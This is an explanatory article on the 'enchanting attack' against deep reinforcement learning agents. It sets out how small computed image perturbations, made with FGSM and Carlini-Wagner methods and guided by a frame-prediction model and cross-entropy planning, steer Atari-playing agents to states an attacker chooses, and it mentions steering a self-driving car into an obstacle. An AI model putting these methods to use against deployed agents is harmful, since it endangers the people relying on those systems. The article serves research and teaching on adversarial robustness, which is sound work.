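# Enchanting attacks: steering a reinforcement learning agent to a chosen state

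## What is an enchanting attack?

An enchanting attack steers a trained reinforcement learning agent into a situation that an attacker has chosen beforehand. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each step, the attacker slightly alters the images the agent receives, so that the agent's own actions lead it to the chosen situation. The attacker does not change the agent's program or its surroundings. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* and tested it on agents that play Atari video games.

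### An agent that plays Pong

Pong is the simplest of those games. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side tries to get it past the other. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the player controls the right paddle and the computer the left. The player picks one of six actions at each step: do nothing, press fire, push the joystick right or left, or push it either way while firing. The agent takes the player's place, and everything around it is the environment, which returns a new screen and a reward after each action. Under the usual scheme, described in the tutorial *pong RL*, the reward is +1 when the ball passes the opponent, −1 when it passes the agent, and 0 at every other step. An episode is a complete game, which ends when one side reaches 21.

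The state is the true situation of the environment, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and the score. An Atari console keeps all of this in 128 bytes of memory, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. The observation is what the agent receives, normally a picture of the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. An enchanting attack changes the observation but not the state. When the attacker alters the picture, the ball in the game keeps moving as before, but the agent may respond to it differently.

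The rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the return, as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

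where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a point that the agent wins a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of a point that it wins at once.

The network receives a reduced version of the screen, in a format that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) established in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and later Atari work adopted. Their program turns each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and cuts out an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four squares so that the network can infer movement, because a single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The stack contains 28,224 numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them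 slightly. In most games, the 2013 agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so it made 15 decisions a second at 60 frames a second.

Lin and colleagues attacked two kinds of agent, which choose actions differently. The deep Q-network (DQN), from the 2013 paper, gives every action a score called the Q-value, which estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The network has one output per action, up to 18 for the full joystick according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), from the 2016 paper, gives every action a probability. Its policy output is a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the agent picks its action at random with these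 probabilities. If "up" has a probability of 0.9 and "down" has 0.1, the agent goes down one time in ten on average.

To make a DQN take a particular action, an attacker only has to raise that action's score just above the others. If the target is an A3C agent that samples its actions, the attacker has to push the action's probability close to one for the agent to take it reliably.

### Adversarial examples

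Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation based on a unit that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. When $n$ is large, the sum can therefore change a lot even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. For the 28,224 numbers of the Atari input, changing each by one thousandth of the brightness range shifts the sum by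 about 28 times the average size of the weights. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation for the particular network.

Convolutional networks, the image-processing type that DQN and A3C use, can have this weakness even before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) later studied such networks with random weights in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For an input $x$ of $d$ numbers, they proved that an adversarial example very probably lies at a distance on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from $x$, which is about as close as possible, and that a single step of gradient descent finds it. The proof covers untrained networks with smooth activation functions. The Atari networks are trained and use rectifiers, which are not smooth, so the evidence for them remains experimental.

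An attacker with white-box access can work out directly which way to move each pixel. White-box access means knowing the policy network's architecture and weights, so the attacker can compute its gradients, which measure how fast each output changes as each pixel changes. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs. Lin and colleagues assumed white-box access, which is a strong assumption because it amounts to having a copy of the victim's policy.

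### From a wrong action to a chosen destination

To launch an enchanting attack, the attacker picks a target state $s_g$ and a horizon $H$, the number of steps within which the agent should reach that state. At each step, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the agent take a particular action, called the target action. The game then moves on by its ordinary rules and produces a new, true observation for the attacker to alter. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects pellets and avoids ghosts (Farama Foundation, *Ms PacMan*), the target state might be a corner of the maze with a ghost closing in from either side. The attacker cannot place Ms. Pac-Man there or move the ghosts. It can only induce actions that the agent could have taken unprompted, so the attack cannot produce a situation that no sequence of $H$ actions would bring about.

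Attacks on agents were new at the time, and the first ones had a simpler aim. In February 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that small changes to the input can fool game-playing agents, as they can image classifiers. They trained agents on four Atari games with the algorithms DQN, A3C and TRPO, and perturbed every observation with a fast one-step method. Each perturbation pushed the network away from the action it rated best, regardless of which action replaced it. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. One variant allowed large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, the best such perturbation effectively drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

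The attacker only has to change the picture by 0.001, but a change that small disappears when the picture is stored at the usual 8 bits per pixel. The attacker therefore has to write it directly into the network's input.

Huang and colleagues' attack is reward-minimising, meaning that it aims only to lower the agent's score. Lin and colleagues named it the uniform attack because it alters the agent's input at every step. They objected that constant tampering is easier to detect and that much of it is wasted. In Pong, for example, an altered picture achieves nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. Their paper therefore proposes a strategically-timed attack alongside the enchanting attack. The strategically-timed attack also aims to lower the score, but it alters the input only at selected steps.

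Choosing which steps to attack is hard because an episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ choices, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred steps. Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead of an exact solution. At each step, the attacker compares the probabilities that the policy gives to its most and least preferred actions. (For a DQN, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities.) A wide gap means that the choice of action matters, as when the ball is about to reach the paddle. If the gap reaches a threshold $\beta$, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the action it rated worst. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the observation unchanged. A higher threshold leads to fewer attacks. On average over five Atari games, this method did as much damage as the uniform attack while altering only about 25% of the steps.

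Both of these attacks resemble an attack on an image classifier, in that the attacker wants bad outputs, either everywhere or where they do the most damage. Steering an agent to a chosen state has no counterpart in image classification. An attacker may be able to choose which wrong label a classifier returns, but that label does not affect the next picture. An agent's action changes the state, which determines both the next observation and what the agent can do from there, so the effects of forced actions accumulate. In Pong, one forced action moves the paddle slightly, but a series of them can leave it at the top of the screen while the ball goes by at the bottom. With six actions to choose from, five steps allow 7,776 different sequences, although many of them end in the same state.

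In an enchanting attack, no single action has to be a blunder, and reaching the target state need not lower the agent's score. The attacker may want the agent there for reasons the reward does not measure. A lower score also doesn't prove that the attack worked, because success depends on how close the agent ends up to the target state.

Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who leads a self-driving car, controlled by a deep reinforcement learning agent, into a particular obstacle. The example shows why someone might want to choose the end state, but they did not test it. They tested the attack on five games, and in three of them it succeeded in more than 70% of trials when the target state was under 40 steps away.

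Yen-Chen Lin wrote the paper with Min Sun, Zhang-Wei Hong, Yuan-Hong Liao and Meng-Li Shih, all at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, and with Ming-Yu Liu. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in March 2017 and presented a second in April, in the workshop track of the machine learning conference ICLR in Toulon. The third, the version of record, appeared in August at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, in Melbourne. In it they describe the enchanting attack as, as far as they know, the first planning-based attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent.

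The attacker first searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the target state, using a model that predicts the game's future images. The attacker then perturbs the current observation so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence, and plans again from the state the agent actually reaches.

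## How does changing the image force one chosen action?

Suppose the target action in Pong is "up", but the agent would go down if it received the true screen. The attacker needs a small change to the picture that makes the agent choose "up". Random changes would mostly cancel out, but an attacker with a copy of the policy network can calculate how changing each of the 28,224 numbers in the observation would affect the agent's choice.

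### The gradient of a score

Let $x$ be the observation and $Z_a(x)$ the network's score for action $a$. In a DQN, the scores are the Q-values. In A3C, they are the logits, the inputs to the softmax. The derivative $\partial Z_a / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score of action $a$ changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. The 28,224 derivatives make up the gradient, $\nabla_x Z_a(x)$.

Training uses the same kind of calculation. Backpropagation works back through the network's layers to find how much each weight contributed to an error, and the training program then adjusts the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation back to the pixels. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so the attacker doesn't need to test them one at a time.

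It isn't enough to raise the score of "up", because the same change might raise "down" even more. The attacker has to close the gap between the target action $t$ and its best rival $r$, and the relevant gradient is a difference:

$$g = \nabla_x Z_t(x) - \nabla_x Z_r(x)$$

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 adds 0.0003 to "up" and 0.0001 to "down", the gap between them shrinks by 0.0002, so the attacker brightens that pixel. When brightening a pixel would widen the gap, the attacker darkens it. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) use the difference between the two actions' gradients to find the smallest change that makes an Atari agent switch to another action.

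### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to turn a gradient into a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes only one step. To aim it at a target action, the attacker defines a loss that falls as the action's probability $\pi(t \mid x)$ rises, and moves every pixel in the direction that lowers this loss:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right), \qquad J = -\log \pi(t \mid x)$$

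The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by $\epsilon$, no matter how much it affects the loss. This is the best the attacker can do if no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, any number of pixels may change, and the loss changes linearly over that distance.

Huang and colleagues used the method to push agents away from their best action. They computed the loss for that action and added the step instead of subtracting it. A tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change which action a DQN chooses, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. They therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax when computing the perturbation. The agent itself still took the action with the highest Q-value.

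*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), which appeared two months before the enchanting attack, used the method to push a DQN toward particular actions. It also tested the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses the gradient to pick a few influential pixels and changes only those.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

For the enchanting attack, Lin and colleagues chose a slower and more precise method, because it could break several of the defences that existed at the time. It comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who designed it for image classifiers. With an agent as the victim, the target action takes the place of the wrong label. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that produces the target:

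$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $C$ is the network's choice, and the last condition keeps all $n$ pixels within the valid range of brightness. A method that follows gradients can't handle the condition on $C$ directly, because the network either picks $t$ or doesn't, and nothing in between shows whether the search is getting closer. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty that shrinks gradually:

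$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\right)$$

This is the best rival's score minus the target's score, cut off at zero. If "down" scores 2.0 and "up" scores 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. It reaches zero when "up" draws level and stays there, so the search gains nothing by pushing further. The attacker then minimises a sum:

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ weights the penalty relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the image doesn't change and the attack fails. If it is too large, the search reduces the penalty too aggressively and produces a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner start with a very low value and double it until the attack succeeds.

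They compared seven penalties and found this one the most effective. Earlier attacks had mostly used the cross-entropy loss, the $J$ in the fast gradient sign method. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows steeply further away, so no single value of $c$ works well throughout the search.

At each step of the search, the program computes the sum, finds its gradient with respect to the pixels and changes the pixels slightly to reduce the sum. It then repeats the process with the altered picture. If a third action overtakes "down", the inner maximum switches to that action and the search starts working against it. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a fast variant of gradient descent. In their tests, it usually came close to its best result within 1,000 steps.

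The enchanting attack uses the version that limits the largest change to any single pixel, which mathematicians write as $\|\delta\|_\infty$. Minimising this quantity directly works badly. Only the most altered pixel counts, so the search reduces that one while another grows past it, and then swings back. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every pixel that exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise} \quad c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max\left(|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

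The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the search finds a solution that changes every pixel by less than $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It ends when it can no longer bring every pixel's change below $\tau$.

### The 0.007 setting

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and reports a setting of 0.007, which is about 1.8 of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image. The paper describes this number as a stopping rule, with the optimiser stopping early once the distance between the original and altered images falls below 0.007. This suits a search that starts with large changes and shrinks them. Starting from 1, the threshold $\tau$ needs 48 reductions to fall below 0.007.

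The 0.007 threshold is a stopping rule rather than a limit on perturbation size. The paper does not explain what the attacker did if the optimiser failed to get below it while keeping the target action ahead of the others, so we can't conclude from the threshold that every perturbation was that small.

The best-known picture of an adversarial example, by Goodfellow and colleagues, also uses 0.007, but on a different scale, where it is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On the Atari scale that step is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.007 is nearly two steps and can be preserved when the image is saved in an ordinary format. Smaller changes may be lost. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to a whole grey level after the search, and if rounding spoils the attack, they adjust single pixels until it works again.

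Other Atari experiments used tighter limits. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attacked DQN agents with a limit of 0.003, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 1/255 for its baseline attack on Pong.

### An example with a linear policy

A policy simple enough to work out by hand shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose that each action's score is a weighted sum of the 28,224 inputs, and that "down" leads "up" by 1.5. Let $v_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ in the score for "up" minus its weight in the score for "down", and let the average size of these differences be 0.01. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive $v_i$ and darkens every pixel with a negative one, each by 0.007. The gap then changes by

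$$0.007 \times \sum_i |v_i| = 0.007 \times 28{,}224 \times 0.01 \approx 1.98$$

This is more than the gap of 1.5, so "up" now leads by about 0.48 and the action flips. The smallest change that would close the gap is about 0.0053 per pixel, or 1.4 grey levels. A change of 0.001 per pixel would close only 0.28 of the 1.5.

Random changes of the same size would barely move the gap. If all the differences are exactly 0.01 in size and the attacker picks each direction by coin toss, the gap typically moves by about 0.012, which is 168 times less. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) saw a similar contrast in an A3C agent that plays Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected its score, but fast gradient sign perturbations succeeded at much lower levels.

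The calculation assumes that every pixel can move in either direction. A black pixel can't get any darker, so the attacker has fewer possible changes on a mostly black screen. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can alter all four stacked frames. Lin, Liu and colleagues point out that an agent may already have stored the earlier frames in its memory, where the attacker can't change them. The attacker then controls only the 7,056 pixels of the newest frame. In the linear example, changing these by 0.007 narrows the gap by only 0.49, and flipping the action would take about 0.021 per pixel, or more than five grey levels.

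### What a real network adds

A linear policy has the same gradient for every image, but a real network's gradient changes with the image. The Atari networks are built from rectifiers, units that output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the scores are exactly linear in the pixels. When a unit switches, the effective weights change. The regions where the scores stay linear can be large, however. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the target's score rose almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

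The linear picture explains quite well why small perturbations work, but a single gradient step does not reliably reach a particular target. Carlini and Wagner tested this on classifiers and allowed the fast gradient sign method any step size. With a target picked at random, it succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits and 51% of small photographs, both with ten possible labels. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand labels, it succeeded on 2%. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time raised the success rate to 99–100%. The full Carlini and Wagner attack always reached the target. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the ten-label results are probably a better guide than the ImageNet results.

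Kos and Song's experiment suggests one reason a single step can miss. They took one frame of Pong and changed it in two directions, one along the adversarial perturbation and the other at random. At each point, they recorded which action the agent took most often. The resulting map was fragmented even after they merged actions that have the same effect in the game, and small changes to the image produced sharply different choices. A long step in a fixed direction can therefore pass over the region of the target action and end in the region of a third action.

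The network can also be sensitive to pixels that don't matter to the game. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) set the pixels of Atari screens to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the agent's choice became, according to its own Q-values. In RoadRunner, where a coyote chases the player's bird along a road, an ordinarily trained agent was most sensitive to changes in a part of the screen that it can't visit.

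Researchers disagree about why networks have these weaknesses. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several explanations besides linearity. One is that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space. Another is that networks rely on features that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. The attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right to compute the gradient.

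### Forcing a DQN and forcing A3C

With a DQN, the two scores are level once the penalty $f$ reaches zero, and any further nudge makes the agent choose the target action. The one exception is an agent that still explores, meaning that it sometimes ignores its Q-values and acts at random.

An A3C agent samples its actions, so it can often choose another action when the target's logit is only slightly higher than the rest. If "up" and "down" have equal logits and the other actions have negligible probability, the agent goes up only half the time. If all six logits are equal, it picks the target action one time in six. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the Carlini and Wagner method to make the target the policy's most probable action, but an agent that samples can still choose a different one.

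The remedy is to demand a bigger lead. Carlini and Wagner's formula has a parameter for this, $\kappa$, which keeps the search going until the target leads by a chosen margin:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

With six actions, a lead of $\kappa$ gives the target action a probability of at least $e^\kappa/(e^\kappa+5)$. Guaranteeing 99% requires a $\kappa$ of about 6.2. If the linear example were an A3C policy, the attacker would need to turn a deficit of 1.5 into a lead of 6.2. That would take a change of about 0.027 per pixel, or seven grey levels, which is five times as much as for the DQN version. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero in their experiments, and Lin and colleagues do not report a value.

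Small chances of failure also add up over a long attack. If each forced action works 99% of the time, independently of the others, 40 in a row will work about 67% of the time. If each works 90% of the time, that falls to 1.5%. But one failure need not ruin the attack, because the attacker replans after every step. Some of Pong's six actions are also duplicates, so a wrong action may still move the paddle the right way.

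Agents that don't choose from a short list of actions need a different loss. A simulated robot may output a set of continuous numbers, such as the force at each joint. For these agents, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the gradient that reduces the squared difference between the agent's output and a target action. Vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, often encode a movement as a series of tokens, like words in a sentence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacks them by changing only a patch of the image to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen token at each position. The underlying methods have changed little. For example, *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing agents, offers the fast gradient sign method, its repeated form and the saliency map attack.

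### One step at a time

All these gradients run from the network's output at one step back to the pixels it received at that step, without passing through the game. The calculation for forcing "up" therefore leaves out where the paddle will be afterwards, what the next screen will show and how the agent will respond to it. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise existing white-box attacks for treating each step as independent of the others, which means the attacks can force a different action without doing much long-term harm.

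The same restriction applies to recent models that plan several seconds ahead. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) attacks Alpamayo, a driving model, with 200 gradient steps, computing the gradient from the model's planned movements back to the camera images. The model produces the whole planned path from one set of images, so the gradient covers the full path, but not the new images the car would receive while driving along it.

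In the enchanting attack, the planner handles the long-range steering. It searches for a route to the target state and passes on one target action at a time. The gradient method would force a useless action just as easily as a useful one. The 2017 attack differentiates only the policy, although some later attacks outside Atari take gradients through a model of the environment.

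## How does the attacker choose the sequence of actions?

To choose which action to force, Lin and colleagues first plan as if the attacker could make the agent take any action. The problem is then to find $H$ actions that would move the game from the current state $s_t$ to the target state $s_g$.

The attacker can't try out thousands of action sequences in the victim's game, so it uses predictions to search for one. A frame prediction model takes recent images and a list of actions, and produces the images that would follow.

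### Predicting the next screen

The model's design comes from *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015). That paper's network predicts one frame at a time, using an encoder, a step that brings in the action, and a decoder.

The encoder condenses the last four frames into 2,048 numbers that describe what is on the screen and how it is moving. The action step then changes these numbers to fit the chosen action. In its simplest form, each action $a$ has its own table of weights $W^{(a)}$:

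$$h'_i = \sum_j W^{(a)}_{ij} h_j + b_i$$

Here $h$ is the encoder's output, $h'$ is the description of the next frame and $b$ is a list of constants. The step is multiplicative because the action selects the weights that multiply all the other numbers, rather than being added to them.

With 18 actions, these tables would hold more than 75 million weights. Oh and colleagues replaced them with three matrices:

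$$h' = W^{dec}\left(W^{enc} h \odot W^{a} a\right) + b$$

In this version, $a$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the chosen action, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. $W^{enc}$ turns the description into 2,048 factors, the action scales each factor up or down, and $W^{dec}$ combines the results. This design takes about 8.4 million weights and lets similar actions share what the network has learned. That suits Atari, where "up" and "up while firing" move the player in the same way. After training on the submarine game Seaquest, the factors for such pairs of actions were positively correlated.

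The decoder turns $h'$ back into a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels. To look further ahead, the program feeds the predicted picture back into the network as if it were real, together with the next action.

Oh and colleagues also trained a version of the model that received no actions as input. In Seaquest, it predicted the other objects correctly but stopped predicting the submarine correctly after a few steps. Such a model would be useless for planning, because every sequence of actions would lead to the same prediction.

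Small errors can grow when a network builds on its own predictions. Oh and colleagues therefore trained it in three phases, first to predict one step ahead, then three and finally five. For $K$ steps, training minimises the average squared error over all the predicted frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_i \sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \hat{x}^{(i)}_{t+k} - x^{(i)}_{t+k} \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is a real frame, $\hat{x}$ is its prediction and $i$ numbers the recorded games. Since the encoder takes four frames, the fifth prediction rests entirely on frames that the network itself produced.

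The training data for each game was about 500,000 frames of play by a DQN that took a random action 30% of the time. The random actions help in planning an attack because the network learns from them what happens after moves that a good player would avoid.

The predictions looked reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game, but a small error could still ruin one. In one example, a version of the network that takes one frame at a time and keeps a memory placed the player one or two pixels from its true position. The real player had reached a crossing and turned upwards, while the predicted player was still in the corridor and had to keep moving right. A planner using such a prediction could send the agent down the wrong passage. The network also had trouble with small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, and with objects that appear at random. These problems later made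 the enchanting attack less effective in two of its five games.

### Ranking a plan by its last frame

Let $M$ be the prediction model, applied $H$ times. The predicted state at the end of a plan is

$$s^M_{t+H} = M(s_t, A_{t:t+H})$$

where $A_{t:t+H}$ is the sequence of $H$ actions that starts at step $t$. (Lin and colleagues write the sequence as $a_t$ to $a_{t+H}$, which would be one action too many.) They rank each plan by the distance between this prediction and the target:

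$$D(s_g, s^M_{t+H}) = \left\| s_g - s^M_{t+H} \right\|_2$$

This is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two images. Lin and colleagues treat the observed image as the state, so the attacker's target is also an image. Only the last frame affects the ranking.

Pixel distance is easy to compute but is a poor measure of how far the agent is from the target state. Suppose a Pong paddle is 16 pixels high, 4 pixels wide and brighter than the background by 0.5, and the predicted frame matches the target in every other way. If the paddle ends up 4 pixels too low, 32 pixels differ and the distance is about 2.8. If it ends up 16 pixels too low, 128 pixels differ and the distance is about 5.7. At 60 pixels too low, the distance is still about 5.7, because the predicted and target paddles already stopped overlapping at 16 pixels. The ranking can therefore guide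 the search only once some sampled plans bring the paddle close enough to overlap its target position.

Small objects also have little effect on the squared error. Oh and colleagues attribute their network's trouble with bullets to this, since getting a few pixels wrong adds almost nothing to the total. Similarly, a plan that puts Ms. Pac-Man in the wrong corridor could rank above one that puts her in the right corridor but gets a larger part of the screen slightly wrong.

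Lin and colleagues point out that other distance measures would work in the same planner. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, had already used one that avoids part of this problem. Their robot arm pushes objects across a table. The user marks a pixel on an object and the place where it should go, and the planner ranks each plan by the predicted probability that the pixel arrives there, regardless of how the rest of the picture looks.

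More recent planners often compare learned descriptions of images instead of pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model that also controls robots, plans towards a goal image this way. But a learned description doesn't guarantee a good measure of progress either, and *Time-to-Goal* (2026) tries to replace the squared distance with a measure that reflects how far the agent has advanced towards the goal.

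### The cross-entropy method

With a way to score plans, the attacker could in principle score all of them and pick the best. There are far too many, so Lin and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which samples plans at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Give every action an equal chance at each of the $H$ steps.
2. Sample $N = 2{,}000$ sequences of $H$ actions from these probabilities.
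3. Predict the final frame of each sequence and measure its distance to the target.
4. Keep the $K = 400$ sequences that come closest.
5. At each step, set the probability of every action to its share among the 400.
6. Go back to point 2, until there have been $J = 5$ rounds.
7. Use the closest sequence from the last round as the plan.

Lin and colleagues give a value for $J$ but don't define it. It is evidently the number of rounds, because Finn and Levine use $J$ that way in a nearly identical algorithm. The equal chances at the start are also an assumption, though a standard one.

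The name comes from the theory behind the fifth point. The method looks for the probabilities that come closest to an ideal distribution over good solutions, and it measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler distance, also known as cross-entropy. When the choices at different steps are independent, the answer turns out to be simple counting. (The cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers is related, but it has a different job.)

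*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates this with a guessing game. The program has to find a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and its only feedback is the number of correct positions in each guess. It makes 50 guesses per round, keeps the best tenth, and settles on the correct string after three rounds. That takes 150 guesses, compared with 1,024 possible strings.

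The method works well here because a partly correct guess scores better than a completely wrong one. If the score showed only whether the whole string was right, most rounds would not help the program improve its guesses. The paddle example has the same weakness when every sampled plan ends far from the target.

Lin and colleagues keep a fifth of the sampled sequences. De Boer and colleagues typically keep between 1% and 10% in a closely related version of the method. Keeping more narrows the search more slowly but reduces the risk of losing a useful action early. If an action appears in none of the kept sequences at some step, its probability at that step becomes zero and it can't return. With 18 equally likely actions and 400 kept sequences, each action should appear about 22 times at every step by chance alone, so an accidental loss in the first round is very unlikely.

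The search can still settle on a poor plan. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which uses the same method to plan towards a goal image, notes that the search is not guaranteed to find the best solution and gets harder as the number of possible actions grows.

### One round by hand

A corridor is simple enough to follow the calculation. The agent starts at cell 0, moves one cell left (L) or right (R) at each step, and should be at cell +3 after five moves. That takes four moves to the right and one to the left, in any order, so 5 of the 32 possible sequences succeed. In the first round, both moves have a probability of 0.5 at every step. Suppose the program samples these ten sequences:

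| Sequence | Final cell | Distance to +3 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R L R R | +3 | 0 | yes |
| R L R R L | +1 | 2 | yes |
| R R R L L | +1 | 2 | yes |
| L R R L R | +1 | 2 | yes |
| L R L R L | −1 | 4 | no |
| R L L R L | −1 | 4 | no |
| L L R L R | −1 | 4 | no |
| R L L L R | −1 | 4 | no |
| L L R L L | −3 | 6 | no |
| L R L L L | −3 | 6 | no |

Three of the four kept sequences go right at the first step, so the new probability of "right" there is 3/4. The same count for the other steps gives

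$$p(\text{right}) = (0.75,\; 0.75,\; 0.75,\; 0.5,\; 0.5)$$

The update raises the chance that a randomly sampled sequence ends at cell +3 from 15.6% to 31.6%. The program would now sample another ten sequences, about three of which should reach the target, and count again.

The example also shows why the attacker uses a sequence that the program sampled. Suppose the search has found all five solutions and keeps them in equal numbers. Each solution has its single move to the left at a different step, so "right" has a probability of 0.8 at every step. Picking the most probable move each time would give five moves to the right, and the agent would overshoot to cell +5. The best sampled sequence avoids this because the planner has checked it as a whole.

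### 10,000 predictions for one action

Five rounds of 2,000 samples make 10,000 predicted sequences for every real step of the game. At a horizon of 40, choosing a single action requires 400,000 predicted frames. At 120, the longest horizon Lin and colleagues tried, it requires 1.2 million.

For long sequences, this is still a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Seaquest uses all 18 joystick actions, according to the Farama Foundation, so there are 5,832 possible sequences of three actions. The planner could check all of them with fewer predictions than it already makes. There are almost 1.9 million sequences of five actions, and 10,000 samples cover about half a percent of them. For 40 actions, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{50}$. The search can succeed only because many different sequences lead to nearly the same picture, and because partly good plans shift the probabilities toward better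 actions.

An attacker could reduce the number of possible sequences by holding each action for several steps. *Robustness via Retrying* (2018) does this with a robot arm, repeating each action three times so that a horizon of 15 steps requires only five choices. If an Atari attacker held each action for four steps, a 40-step plan would have ten choices and about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ possible sequences. The attacker would have less precise control, which could matter in a maze with narrow turns.

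The amount of computation matters less in an Atari emulator, which waits for the next action, than it would in the physical world. In real time, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second leaves 67 milliseconds for each search. Lin and colleagues do not report how long their searches took. For a rough comparison, *LeWorldModel* runs 30 rounds of 300 sequences, or 9,000 in all, and predicts compact descriptions, which take less computation than full images. *LeWAM* (2026) timed this search at an average of 1.62 plans a second over four tasks. *LeWAM*'s own planner, which improves a plan with five gradient steps, made 52.5 plans a second.

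Finn and Levine sped up their robot's planning by searching much less. The first plan used four rounds of 40 samples, and every later one used a single round of 20. Each plan covered only three steps, about 800 milliseconds, and held one command constant throughout. This let the robot compute new commands about every 200 milliseconds but limited it to short pushes. An attacker who wants to lead an agent to a distant state can't shorten the planning horizon in the same way.

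### Replanning after every step

After trying to force the first action of the plan, the attacker discards the remaining $H - 1$ actions and repeats the search from the state the agent actually reached. Lin and colleagues replan so that the attack can recover if the previous perturbation failed.

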